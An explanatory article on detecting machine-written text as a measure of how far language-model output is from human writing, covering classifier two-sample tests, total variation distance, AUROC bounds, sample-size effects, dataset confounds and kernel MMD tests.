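# Detecting machine-written text as a measure of how far language models are from human writers

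## What does it mean that machine-written text can be told apart from human text?

Text from large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, differs statistically from text that people write, and programs called detectors can use the difference to tell them apart. Detectors are older than ChatGPT. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces examples back to 2019, when researchers were trying to catch the output of GPT-2 and machine-made fake news. The best detectors now make very few mistakes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a short prompt and one document at a time. It caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one human text out of 9,687.

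Most people who run a detector want to know whether a particular student, reviewer or journalist wrote a particular document. Detection can also measure how much a model's writing differs from human writing. If a program can reliably sort a model's texts from people's, the model does not write as those people do, and the program's success rate gives some idea of how large the difference is. Interpreting that rate correctly requires knowing exactly which texts are being compared.

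### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

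The next-token probabilities also fix a probability for every whole text. Suppose "Berlin" has probability 0.95 and a full stop after "Berlin" has probability 0.6 (both numbers are invented). The continuation "Berlin." then has probability 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. For a text of n tokens the rule is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. So a language model amounts to an enormous list of possible texts with a probability beside each one, in other words a distribution over texts. To claim that a model writes differently from people is to claim that some texts, or some kinds of text, are more probable under the model than they are among people. What a user sees also depends on the decoding rule, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a developer can change that rule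 while leaving the model alone.

In pretraining, the first of two stages of training, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, and there is good reason to expect its output to resemble its training text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of this for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one in today's chatbots. The paper considers tests of limited size that use a window of k tokens to distinguish the network's continuation from the real one. If such a test worked, it could be used to reduce the network's prediction error by moving probability away from the continuations that the test identifies as the network's. So if a network is large enough and its prediction error is already as low as its size allows, these tests can barely distinguish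 its continuations from real ones. A bigger test, or one with a longer window, might still succeed. The theorem also concerns closeness to the training text, which need not all be written by humans. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for its Claude Opus 5.

In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards, to make it act as an assistant. The goal is no longer to write like ordinary people. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the new target as responses that are helpful, polished, structured and popular with raters, which is much narrower than web text. Developers do usually keep the result close to the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues,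 2025) describes the leading language models as systems trained to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the base model's predictions. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained, so findings about "AI text" are normally about post-trained models and may not hold for base models.

### Human text is a distribution too

People do not all write from one distribution either. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) uses the linguists' term "variety of language" for a population of texts defined by facts outside the text: the writers' social background, the situation they are writing in, and the period. Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are one variety, and the emails of an insurance office this year would be another. Any collection a researcher can obtain is a sample from some such population, and it may be a poor one. The human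 reference text is the writing a researcher compares with a model's output, and every measurement of detectability is relative to it.

Human populations are easy to tell apart by their writing, and so are individual people. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it named the reviewer in 55% of cases. Those reviewers write recognisably unlike their colleagues, in their wording or in what they choose to say. Being able to tell a text apart from a reference collection therefore doesn't prove that it is inhuman. A useful comparison holds topic, genre, period and length as steady as possible and examines the remaining difference.

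Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four models each write a counterpart of similar length and content for every passage. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests how the choice of human baseline affects detection. It estimates the share of AI-modified text in scientific publications twice, once against a pooled human baseline and once against a baseline from the same country and field, then repeats both estimates on publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since hardly any AI text existed in 2021, any sizeable AI share estimated for that year must come from the choice of baseline.

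What counts as machine text is as much a choice as what counts as human text. Geng and Poibeau point out that detectors usually target what models write in response to the most common and direct prompts, which is a small part of what models can write. Benchmarks and detectors also differ in how they treat human text edited by a model. One benchmark collected by Desai and colleagues counts such text as AI prose, though the median edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a threshold. A claim like "AI text is 97% detectable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human and machine texts were compared.

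### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether machine text is detectable may want to know who wrote one document, whether two collections of text come from the same distribution, or how far apart the two distributions are. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats these questions separately. It uses single-instance detection to judge one text, a two-sample test to judge whether two collections differ, and the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between distributions.

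An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose people use the word "moreover" in 10% of their essays, a model uses it in 12%, and there is no other difference between them.

- Given one essay, and even odds on who wrote it, the best possible guesser is right 51% of the time, which is useless for accusing anybody.
- Given 10,000 essays from each side, "moreover" turns up in about 1,000 of the human ones and 1,200 of the model's. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 tries, so the collections certainly differ.
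- The distance between the two is two percentage points. (This is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) More essays would pin the figure down more precisely without making it any bigger.

If a program can sort single documents into human and machine-written text with almost no errors, the two collections must differ by a lot. If it fails, the model may still write differently from people. A statistical test can also give overwhelming evidence that the collections differ even when the difference is small.

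Machine-written text can also be measured across a collection when it can't be identified reliably in single documents. Because detectors were unstable on individual texts, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) uses word frequencies to estimate the share of peer reviews in a collection that a model wrote or substantially changed, without classifying each one. The distance between language models and human writers is likewise a property of collections, and verdicts on single documents matter only as data for measuring it.

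### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, with these invented results:

| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human texts | 20 | 980 |
| 1,000 machine texts | 100 missed, 900 caught: 900 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector labels as machine-written, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of machine texts that it fails to flag, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Most detectors give each text a score and label everything above some threshold as machine-written. As Jabarian and Imas explain, a higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. One rate is therefore of little use without the other, since a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero but misses every machine text.

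The same detector output can also give different error rates depending on how verdicts are counted. In a July 2026 test of three detectors, the research organisation Epoch AI counted text as detected only if the verdict was "AI", although two of the three sometimes return "Mixed". Desai and colleagues counted text that Pangram calls AI-assisted as half AI.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three machine texts score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The result depends on both the detector and the two collections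 of text. Geng and Poibeau cite AUROCs for the detector Binoculars of about 0.55 on text from Claude, which is close to chance, and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

### The kinds of test

Trained detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Likelihood-based detectors, such as Binoculars, don't need this training and instead use how probable a text is under a language model. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes not needing training as a practical advantage, because nobody can train a new detector for every subject and every model. Two-sample tests compare two collections of text to determine whether, and sometimes how much, they differ. Human judges read a text and guess whether a person or a machine wrote it.

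People are mostly bad at guessing whether a machine wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, though it also cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing do well. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human news, even when a small model wrote it. Programs can detect differences that these readers miss. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a word-association task in which a simple classifier identified the machine's answers 91% of the time, compared with 47% for human judges. A model that fools people may therefore still be far from them statistically, so detectability is defined as the success of the best available test. That success gives only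 a lower bound on how far the model is from human writers, since someone may find a better test.

### Why safety researchers care

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a system acting much as humans would. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced systems trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had earlier put part of this idea in mathematical form. It shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. Such arguments depend on close imitation, and a detector that identifies a model's text nearly every time seems to be evidence that the imitation is not close. How much this evidence weakens the arguments depends on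 what the detector is picking up, which could be frequent use of certain phrases or something about the model's choice of content and actions.

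## How does a classifier's accuracy measure the distance between two collections of text?

Suppose a program learns to separate a model's texts from human ones and then labels 55% of new texts correctly, where guessing would get 50% right. The extra five points might be luck. If the experimenter collected the texts carefully, we can use the accuracy figure both to determine whether they are luck and, if they aren't, to estimate how far the model's writing is from the human writing.

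### The classifier two-sample test

The idea of testing for a difference by training a classifier goes back to the statistician Jerome Friedman in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps, which look like this for text:

1. Collect equal numbers of human and machine texts, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
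3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that a text is machine-written.
4. Run it on the test part, count a text as "machine" when that probability is above 1/2, and record the share of correct labels.
5. Work out how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if both collections came from the same distribution. This is the p-value. If it is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, conclude that the distributions differ.

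If the two collections come from the same distribution, a classifier has a 1/2 chance of labeling each test text correctly. The number of correct labels among n test texts then follows a binomial distribution, so the accuracy has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For large n, the accuracy is approximately normally distributed. These results don't depend on the type of classifier or on any property of language.

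With 1,000 test texts, the standard deviation is √(1/4000), or about 0.016. An accuracy of 55% is therefore 3.2 standard deviations above chance, and a classifier guessing at random would score that high less than once in a thousand tries. With 100 test texts, the standard deviation is 0.05, and random guessing would reach 55% about one time in six.

The test texts have to be new to the classifier. A large classifier can memorise its training texts and label all of them correctly even if one person wrote the lot, but memorising doesn't help with texts it has never seen. The cost is that every text spent on training is unavailable for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, meaning its chance of noticing a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is

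Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. For a true accuracy of 55%, the power is about 94% with 1,000 test texts and only 26% with 100.

The test also distinguished between articles from a machine-learning conference on different research topics, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience. It detected a difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of topics, with between 138 and 394 test articles per comparison. When both collections were about Bayesian inference, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials, within the 1% that the significance level allowed.

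### A significant difference can be tiny

With enough texts, even a slight difference becomes statistically significant, as with "moreover" in the earlier example. An accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 test texts is as many standard deviations above chance as 55% on 1,000. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) repeats Friedman's warning that two real collections almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always find a difference. Nobody expects a language model to match human writers exactly, so the size of the difference is more informative than the fact that one exists.

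### From accuracy to total variation distance

Accuracy is closely tied to total variation distance (TV), the largest gap in probability on any one event. For a classifier, the relevant event is that a text lands in the set A of texts it labels as machine-written. A machine text lands there with probability M(A), which is the classifier's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of machine texts it catches. A human text lands there with probability H(A), which is its false-positive rate (FPR). So

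TPR − FPR = M(A) − H(A) ≤ TV,

because TV is the largest such gap over every possible set, and A is only one of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts cleared:

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2 ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

A detector that reaches this limit always exists, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* using Le Cam's lemma, a classical result. The best detector flags every text that the model is at least as likely to write as the humans are. Flagging any other text would add more false positives than correct detections, and clearing a text that the model is more likely to write would remove more correct detections than false positives.

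An invented example makes this concrete. Replies to a customer's complaint open in one of three ways, with these probabilities:

| Opening | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| An apology | 50% | 20% |
| A question | 30% | 30% |
| A summary of the complaint | 20% | 50% |

The best detector flags the replies that open with a summary. It catches 50% of machine replies and wrongly flags 20% of human ones, so the distance is 0.3 and the balanced accuracy is 65%. Michel and Näf point out that the distance is also the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Here, they would match if 30% of the machine's replies switched from opening with a summary to opening with an apology.

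Rearranging the formula shows that TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. The 55% classifier therefore shows a distance of at least 0.1, however many standard deviations its accuracy is from chance. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon's results show that the human and AI-written texts it sorted are at least 0.97 apart, close to the maximum of 1.

### What an AUROC says about distance

AUROC sums up a detector's performance at every threshold, so turning it into a distance takes another step. At any threshold the true-positive rate can't exceed FPR + TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. On a graph of the highest possible true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, the line starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees, and goes flat when it reaches 1. The area under that line is the limit that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove:

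AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| Total variation distance | Best balanced accuracy | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

A detector can catch most machine texts with few false positives only if the distance between the two collections is large. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89.

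Solving the formula for the distance gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). The Binoculars detector's AUROC of 0.55 on text from Claude therefore means the distance is at least about 0.05, while its AUROC of 0.88 on other models' text means a distance of at least 0.51. A better detector might have separated Claude's text from human text easily, so these results don't show that Claude writes more like a person than those models do.

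Even the best possible detector may fall short of the AUROC limit. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution there is some machine distribution for which a detector can reach the limit, but for other pairs of distributions no detector can. In the complaints example, the limit is 0.755 and the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.695. The best detector's AUROC is always at least 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.65 in this example.

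### Why a real classifier gives only a lower bound

The ideal detector would need the exact probability that people would write a given text, which nobody knows, so researchers train a classifier instead. The distance estimated from its accuracy is too small unless the classifier is as accurate as the ideal detector. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the shortfall is twice the classifier's excess error, which is how far its error rate exceeds the ideal detector's. If the ideal detector would be right 80% of the time and the classifier is right 70% of the time, the true distance is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.4.

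A classifier that falls short of the best possible accuracy can miss a difference entirely. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) built two distributions for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy, 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples reached only 50%, the accuracy expected if the distributions were identical. So did a network that was too small, even with plenty of samples. A developer who wants a model to look human could therefore get a flattering result by putting little effort into the classifier.

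The usual cutoff of 0.5 can also hide a difference, particularly when a model's text is odd only once in a while. Michel and Näf simulated this with two distributions that were the same except for 1% of cases. They trained a classifier and tested it on 10,000 samples from each. Its accuracy was no better than chance with a cutoff of 0.5. When they raised the cutoff to 0.7, it flagged only 88 samples, but 75 of them came from the distribution with the odd cases, which is very unlikely to be luck. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best would exaggerate the difference, so they derived an estimator that searches over cutoffs and corrects for the search.

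Test accuracy is itself an estimate, and a lucky draw of test texts can push it too high. For a fixed cutoff, Michel and Näf subtract a margin to get a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of human and machine test texts labelled correctly, and there are m human and n machine texts, the 95% bound is

A₀ + A₁ − 1 − 1.645 × √( A₀(1 − A₀)/m + A₁(1 − A₁)/n ).

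If a classifier is 55% accurate on 500 texts from each side, the best estimate of the distance it can show is 0.1, with a margin of about 0.05. The lower bound at 95% confidence is therefore only about 0.05.

Overfitting can make the measured distance too small or too large. A classifier that has learned quirks of its training texts does worse on new ones, which makes the distance look smaller. But if the test set contains copies of the training texts, the classifier can score well by memorising them, which makes the distance look larger. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* checked for this in ten collections of scientific text by keeping near-duplicates together in either the training set or the test set. Scores fell by only about 0.005, so duplicates had little effect in those collections.

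Calculating a distance directly from word counts, without test texts, can badly overstate it. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, using 500 human passages from each source and 500 machine-written counterparts. Their calculated AUROC for the best detector rose from 58% when they counted single words to 97% when they counted six-word sequences. Much of that rise may come from sparse data, because most six-word sequences occur only once in so small a collection. Two batches of human passages would also appear to have almost nothing in common.

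### How small differences add up

Sadasivan and colleagues expected their limit to make detection harder as models improved and the distance shrank. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to a single sample, and that people trying to identify a machine often have many samples, such as hundreds of posts from one social network account.

Suppose the distance between single human and machine sentences is δ. Then there is some kind of sentence that people write with probability p and the model with probability p + δ. Among n independent sentences, a person will write about pn of that kind and the model about (p + δ)n. The gap between those two counts grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter in each grows only with √n, so the counts eventually separate. A detector that puts its threshold halfway between them makes each type of error with probability at most exp(−nδ²/2).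 The distance between whole n-sentence texts is therefore at least

1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2),

which approaches 1 for any δ above zero. However close the model is to the humans, enough independent samples will give it away.

The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues turns this into a number of sentences:

n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln( 2 / (1 − AUROC) ).

For a per-sentence distance of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, this is 100 × ln 200, or about 530 sentences, which is more than 10,000 words at 20 words a sentence. Halving the distance to 0.05 raises the requirement to about 2,100 sentences, because δ is squared.

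The figure of 530 is rough. The proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC limit of Sadasivan and colleagues, which it often can't. Using the AUROC it is guaranteed to reach, 1/2 + TV/2, raises the requirement to about 920 sentences. But the error bound in the proof is cautious, and most real differences would need less text. Even at the same distance, a detector needs much less text when machines occasionally produce something people never do than when they use a common feature slightly more often. If 45% of human sentences and 55% of machine sentences have some feature, counting it gives an AUROC of 0.99 after about 270 sentences. If 10% of machine sentences have a feature that people never produce, 38 sentences are enough.

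Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source, instead of one, raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. This gain is suspiciously large, since doubling the independent evidence would normally raise the AUROC to about 81%. Some passages may have been in both the training and test pairs. But the general effect is well supported. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that joining several short posts by one author makes them easier to classify, even when they don't form a continuous text.

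### When sentences are not independent

Sentences in a document share a subject and a writer's habits, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. Janga and Zhan (2026) calculate this loss of evidence for tokens in *How Short Is Too Short?* If each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next one's, and the correlation fades with distance, a text's tokens provide only (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or about 54%, as much evidence as the same number of independent tokens. If sentences were correlated in the same way, the number required would rise from 530 to about 980.

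Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for text made up of separate topics, where the sentences within each topic depend on one another. The number of sentences needed for detection rises with the length of the topics and the strength of the dependence. The theorem helps only when the dependence is weak. With a per-sentence distance of 0.1 and topics of ten sentences, the dependence (which runs from 0 to 1) has to stay below about 0.055, or the theorem gives no guarantee for text of any length. In the extreme case, where a writer picks a style at the start and every sentence follows from that choice, more sentences give a detector no new information, so it needs more documents.

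Machine text may also contain many sentences that a person could just as easily have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* that if a share α of the sentences is like this, a detector needs 1/(1 − α)² times as many sentences. If half the sentences are human-like, the average distance per sentence halves and the detector needs four times as many.

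The detector Binoculars catches much more machine-written text when passages are longer. Janga and Zhan tested it on text from two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with thresholds set so that it flagged about 5% of human passages. It caught 11% of 10-token machine passages and 59% of 200-token ones. A threshold set at one length can also be wrong for another, because scores vary more on short texts. When they set the threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of the human passages.

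### A high accuracy can come from many slight differences

The distance therefore depends on the unit of text. If the distance between single human and machine sentences is δ, the distance between documents of n independent sentences is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 30-sentence documents to be 0.97 apart, single sentences must be at least 0.11 apart, but they needn't be much further apart than that. A detector could be almost perfect on such documents and still do little better than chance on their individual sentences.

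Small differences across many features add up in the same way. Bischoff and colleagues compared two bell-shaped distributions whose means differed by a quarter of a standard deviation on every feature. The best possible accuracy is 55% with one feature, 89% with 100 independent features, and above 99.9% with 1,000, even though the two distributions overlap almost completely on any single feature.

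Accuracy is not useful for comparing models once it gets close to 100%. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a crude model and a better one to images of the handwritten digit 1. The better model's images looked more like the real ones, but a classifier distinguished both models' images from real ones with 100% accuracy. Similarly, if a classifier almost always detects the text of two language models, total variation distance on whole documents may not show which model is closer to human writing. Using shorter passages would lower the accuracy enough to compare the models.

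### Confounds

The calculations so far assume that the two collections differ only in who wrote them, but they often differ in other ways, and a classifier will use any difference that separates them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had this problem with image generators. Their classifiers separated generated images from real ones with near-perfect accuracy, whether the images looked good or bad, because all the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They got more informative results by first converting the images into features from a network trained on natural photographs.

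Text collections can have a similar flaw. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* examines several widely used sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters a line, while the machine abstracts had no line breaks. In one set, checking whether a text contained a double space classified it with 99% accuracy. In another, a classifier using only four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) reached an AUROC of 0.996.

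A neural classifier trained on these abstracts, RoBERTa, scored above 0.99 on held-out abstracts from the same sets. (The score is macro-F1, which combines errors on both classes, and 1 is perfect.) On four collections without the formatting difference, it gave every text the same label and scored 0.33. After the researchers standardised spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes in the training texts, its score on those collections rose to 0.65. Its original accuracy correctly measured the distance between two sets of files, but most of that distance came from how people had assembled the files.

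A classifier can separate two collections by topic or source rather than by whether a human or a machine wrote them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test separated conference articles by subject every time, even though all the articles came from the same broad field. Likelihood scores also vary between kinds of human writing. Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all 50-token passages, set so that a log-likelihood detector flagged 5% of the human ones overall. It flagged 13% of human Wikipedia passages and under 1% of human news passages. A comparison of human news with machine-written encyclopedia entries would therefore count some of that gap as a difference between human and machine writing.

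People often suspect that length is a confound. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* cites evidence that ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than human answers to the same prompts, so a detector trained on them tends to mistake long human texts for machine ones. But in most of the ten scientific collections, document length alone separated the two classes poorly.

A matched design removes these differences before the classifier is trained. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) starts from human documents, most of them at least 200 words long. It has a model continue the opening of each document, then compares the model's continuation with the human one. Both continuations share a topic, a genre and an opening. The paper also trims the longer continuation so that both have the same number of tokens. Standardising the formatting would also remove stray line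 breaks.

Two checks help show whether the matching has worked. A classifier trained on formatting alone should do no better than chance. A researcher can also split the human texts at random into two halves and run the whole test on them. If the classifier can distinguish the halves, the procedure has a fault, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets.

Matching the two collections can also remove real differences between the model and human writers. A line break left over from a source file has nothing to do with the model, but a habit of giving long answers does, and trimming removes it from the comparison. Real differences remained in the abstract collections with clean formatting, where the machine abstracts differed from the human ones in average word length and a classifier that used only words and word pairs scored 0.99 or higher. Someone studying word choice should hold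 length fixed, but length is part of what someone is measuring if they want to know whether a model answers questions as a person would.

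## What do kernel tests measure that a classifier does not?

Suppose people who have seen a film always say "it was fun", one model always writes "it was great", and another always writes "a true delight". A classifier can tell either model from the people with 100% accuracy. But the first model's reply shares two of its three words with the human reply, while the second model's shares none. Kernel tests count this partial similarity, so they can show that the first model is closer to the people.

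### Kernels and the MMD formula

A kernel is a function that gives any two texts a similarity score. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses three averages of these scores:

MMD² = (average similarity of two human texts) + (average similarity of two machine texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a human text and a machine text).

If all the texts come from one distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the result is about 0. The result rises when texts resemble their own group more than the other.

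For a calculation by hand, let the kernel count the positions where two replies have the same word, and take three replies from each side:

- Human: "it was fun", "it was long", "a bit dull"
- Machine: "a true delight", "a true classic", "a real delight"

The first two human replies match in two positions and the other human pairs match in none, so the average for human pairs is 2/3. The machine pairs match in two, two and one positions, an average of 5/3. Only the three mixed pairs with "a bit dull" match, and only in the first word, so the average over all nine mixed pairs is 1/3. MMD² is the sum of the human and machine averages minus twice the mixed average, or 2/3 + 5/3 − 2/3 = 5/3. With the same kernel, the models in the opening example have MMD² values of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 and 3 + 3 − 0 = 6 relative to the people.

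Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, and the MMD is the distance between the two collections' average features. In this example, a feature is a word in a given position, such as "a" at the start, which appears in a third of the human replies and all of the machine replies.

### The permutation test

A permutation test checks whether chance could produce a value like 5/3 by shuffling the labels and recalculating. There are 20 ways to label three of the six replies "human". The true labelling gives 5/3, and so does the one with the two names swapped. No other labelling gives more than 10/9, and the average over all 20 is 0. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. With three texts on each side, no difference could be significant at the 5% level. With four there are 70 labellings, and the p-value can fall to about 3%. For larger collections, a program tries a random sample of labellings.

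Shuffling works because labels are interchangeable if both collections come from the same distribution. The test then has exactly the false-alarm rate the experimenter chose (*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). Formulas that replace the shuffling are less dependable on real text. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared human and GPT-4 scientific abstracts, using a related test based on each text's nearest neighbours. When the threshold came from a formula, the false-alarm rate could drift from the intended 5%, and shuffling brought it back. But shuffling doesn't protect against confounds such as the stray line breaks described earlier.

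### The kernel decides which differences count

If the kernel multiplies the lengths of two texts, the MMD is the difference between the two collections' average lengths. Two collections with the same average therefore get 0, even if one of them mixes very long texts with very short ones. Bischoff and colleagues show that adding squared length as a second feature makes the MMD depend on the variance too, and further features capture more of the distribution's shape. A characteristic kernel has so many features that the MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical.

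The usual example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them. The bandwidth σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. The MMD is close to 0 if σ is tiny, because no text counts as similar to any other, or if σ is huge, because all of them do. σ is often set to the median distance between texts. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the embeddings, and different texts can have the same embedding.

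String kernels compare the wording directly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tried several on text from language models. One scored 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. With unlimited data it would detect any difference, but a small sample of long texts may contain no duplicates, so every score is 0. The best kernel counted the positions at which two texts match, as in the film example. It can still miss some differences completely. If one model writes "yes sir" and "no madam" equally often, and another writes "yes madam" and "no sir" equally often, each word is as common in each position for one model as for the other, so the MMD is 0. A classifier that used word pairs would separate the two models perfectly.

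A string kernel gives "the film was dull" and "a tedious movie" a score of 0, while a kernel on embeddings of meaning would rate them as close. The choice can change the result on real essays. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. Measured by meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for the people and 0.824 for the models. Measured by style, it was 0.348 for the people and only 0.089 for the models. These averages are close relatives of the within-collection terms in the MMD formula, so a style kernel would register a difference in variety that a meaning kernel would miss. (Two collections can be equally varied and still differ in what they contain, which the mixed term would pick up.)

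A kernel can compare something other than wording. *AgentProv* (2026) uses models' choices among software tools as its samples. Its kernel equals 1 when two choices in the same situation match, so the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in how often the models make each choice.

### Kernels trained to find a difference

Researchers can also train the kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, have a neural network extract features and then apply a Gaussian kernel to them. They split the data in two, train the network on one part, and run the permutation test on the other. Training maximises

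MMD² / σ₁,

where σ₁ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. For large samples, a higher ratio means a better chance of detecting a real difference. Maximising the MMD alone would be useless, because multiplying every similarity score by 100 raises it without improving the test.

Liu and colleagues also proved that a classifier test is almost a special case of an MMD test. Take a kernel that scores 1/4 when the classifier labels both texts "machine" and 0 otherwise. If the classifier flags a share m of machine texts and a share h of human ones, then

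MMD² = (m² + h² − 2mh)/4 = ((m − h)/2)².

The MMD is therefore |m − h|/2, which is how far the classifier's accuracy is from 1/2. In the earlier example of replies to complaints, where the best detector is 65% accurate, the MMD is 0.15.

A classifier is usually trained to minimise its prediction error, while a deep kernel is trained to maximise the power of the test. A test that counts only the classifier's predicted labels also discards its confidence, so a borderline text counts as much as an obvious one. Training also fixes the classifier's decision rule, but it fixes only the features of a deep kernel, and the test then uses the test data to determine how the two collections differ on those features.

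This made a large difference in small samples. When Liu and colleagues compared 200 real handwritten digits with 200 generated ones, the deep kernel test detected the difference in 56% of trials, and the test based on the classifier's accuracy detected it in 19%. With 400 of each, the rates rose to almost 100% and 65%. With 600 of each, both tests always detected the difference, but an ordinary Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth detected it in only 62% of trials, so the benefit came from the trained features and not from using a kernel.

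### Machine text from many models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied deep kernels to detecting machine-written text, treating the sentences of a paragraph as the sample. They found that training became unstable when the machine texts came from several models. They attribute this to how training raises the MMD, which involves making machine texts more similar to one another under the kernel. This is difficult if their styles differ, and features that bring such texts together can push human texts apart, making the MMD estimate vary widely from sample to sample.

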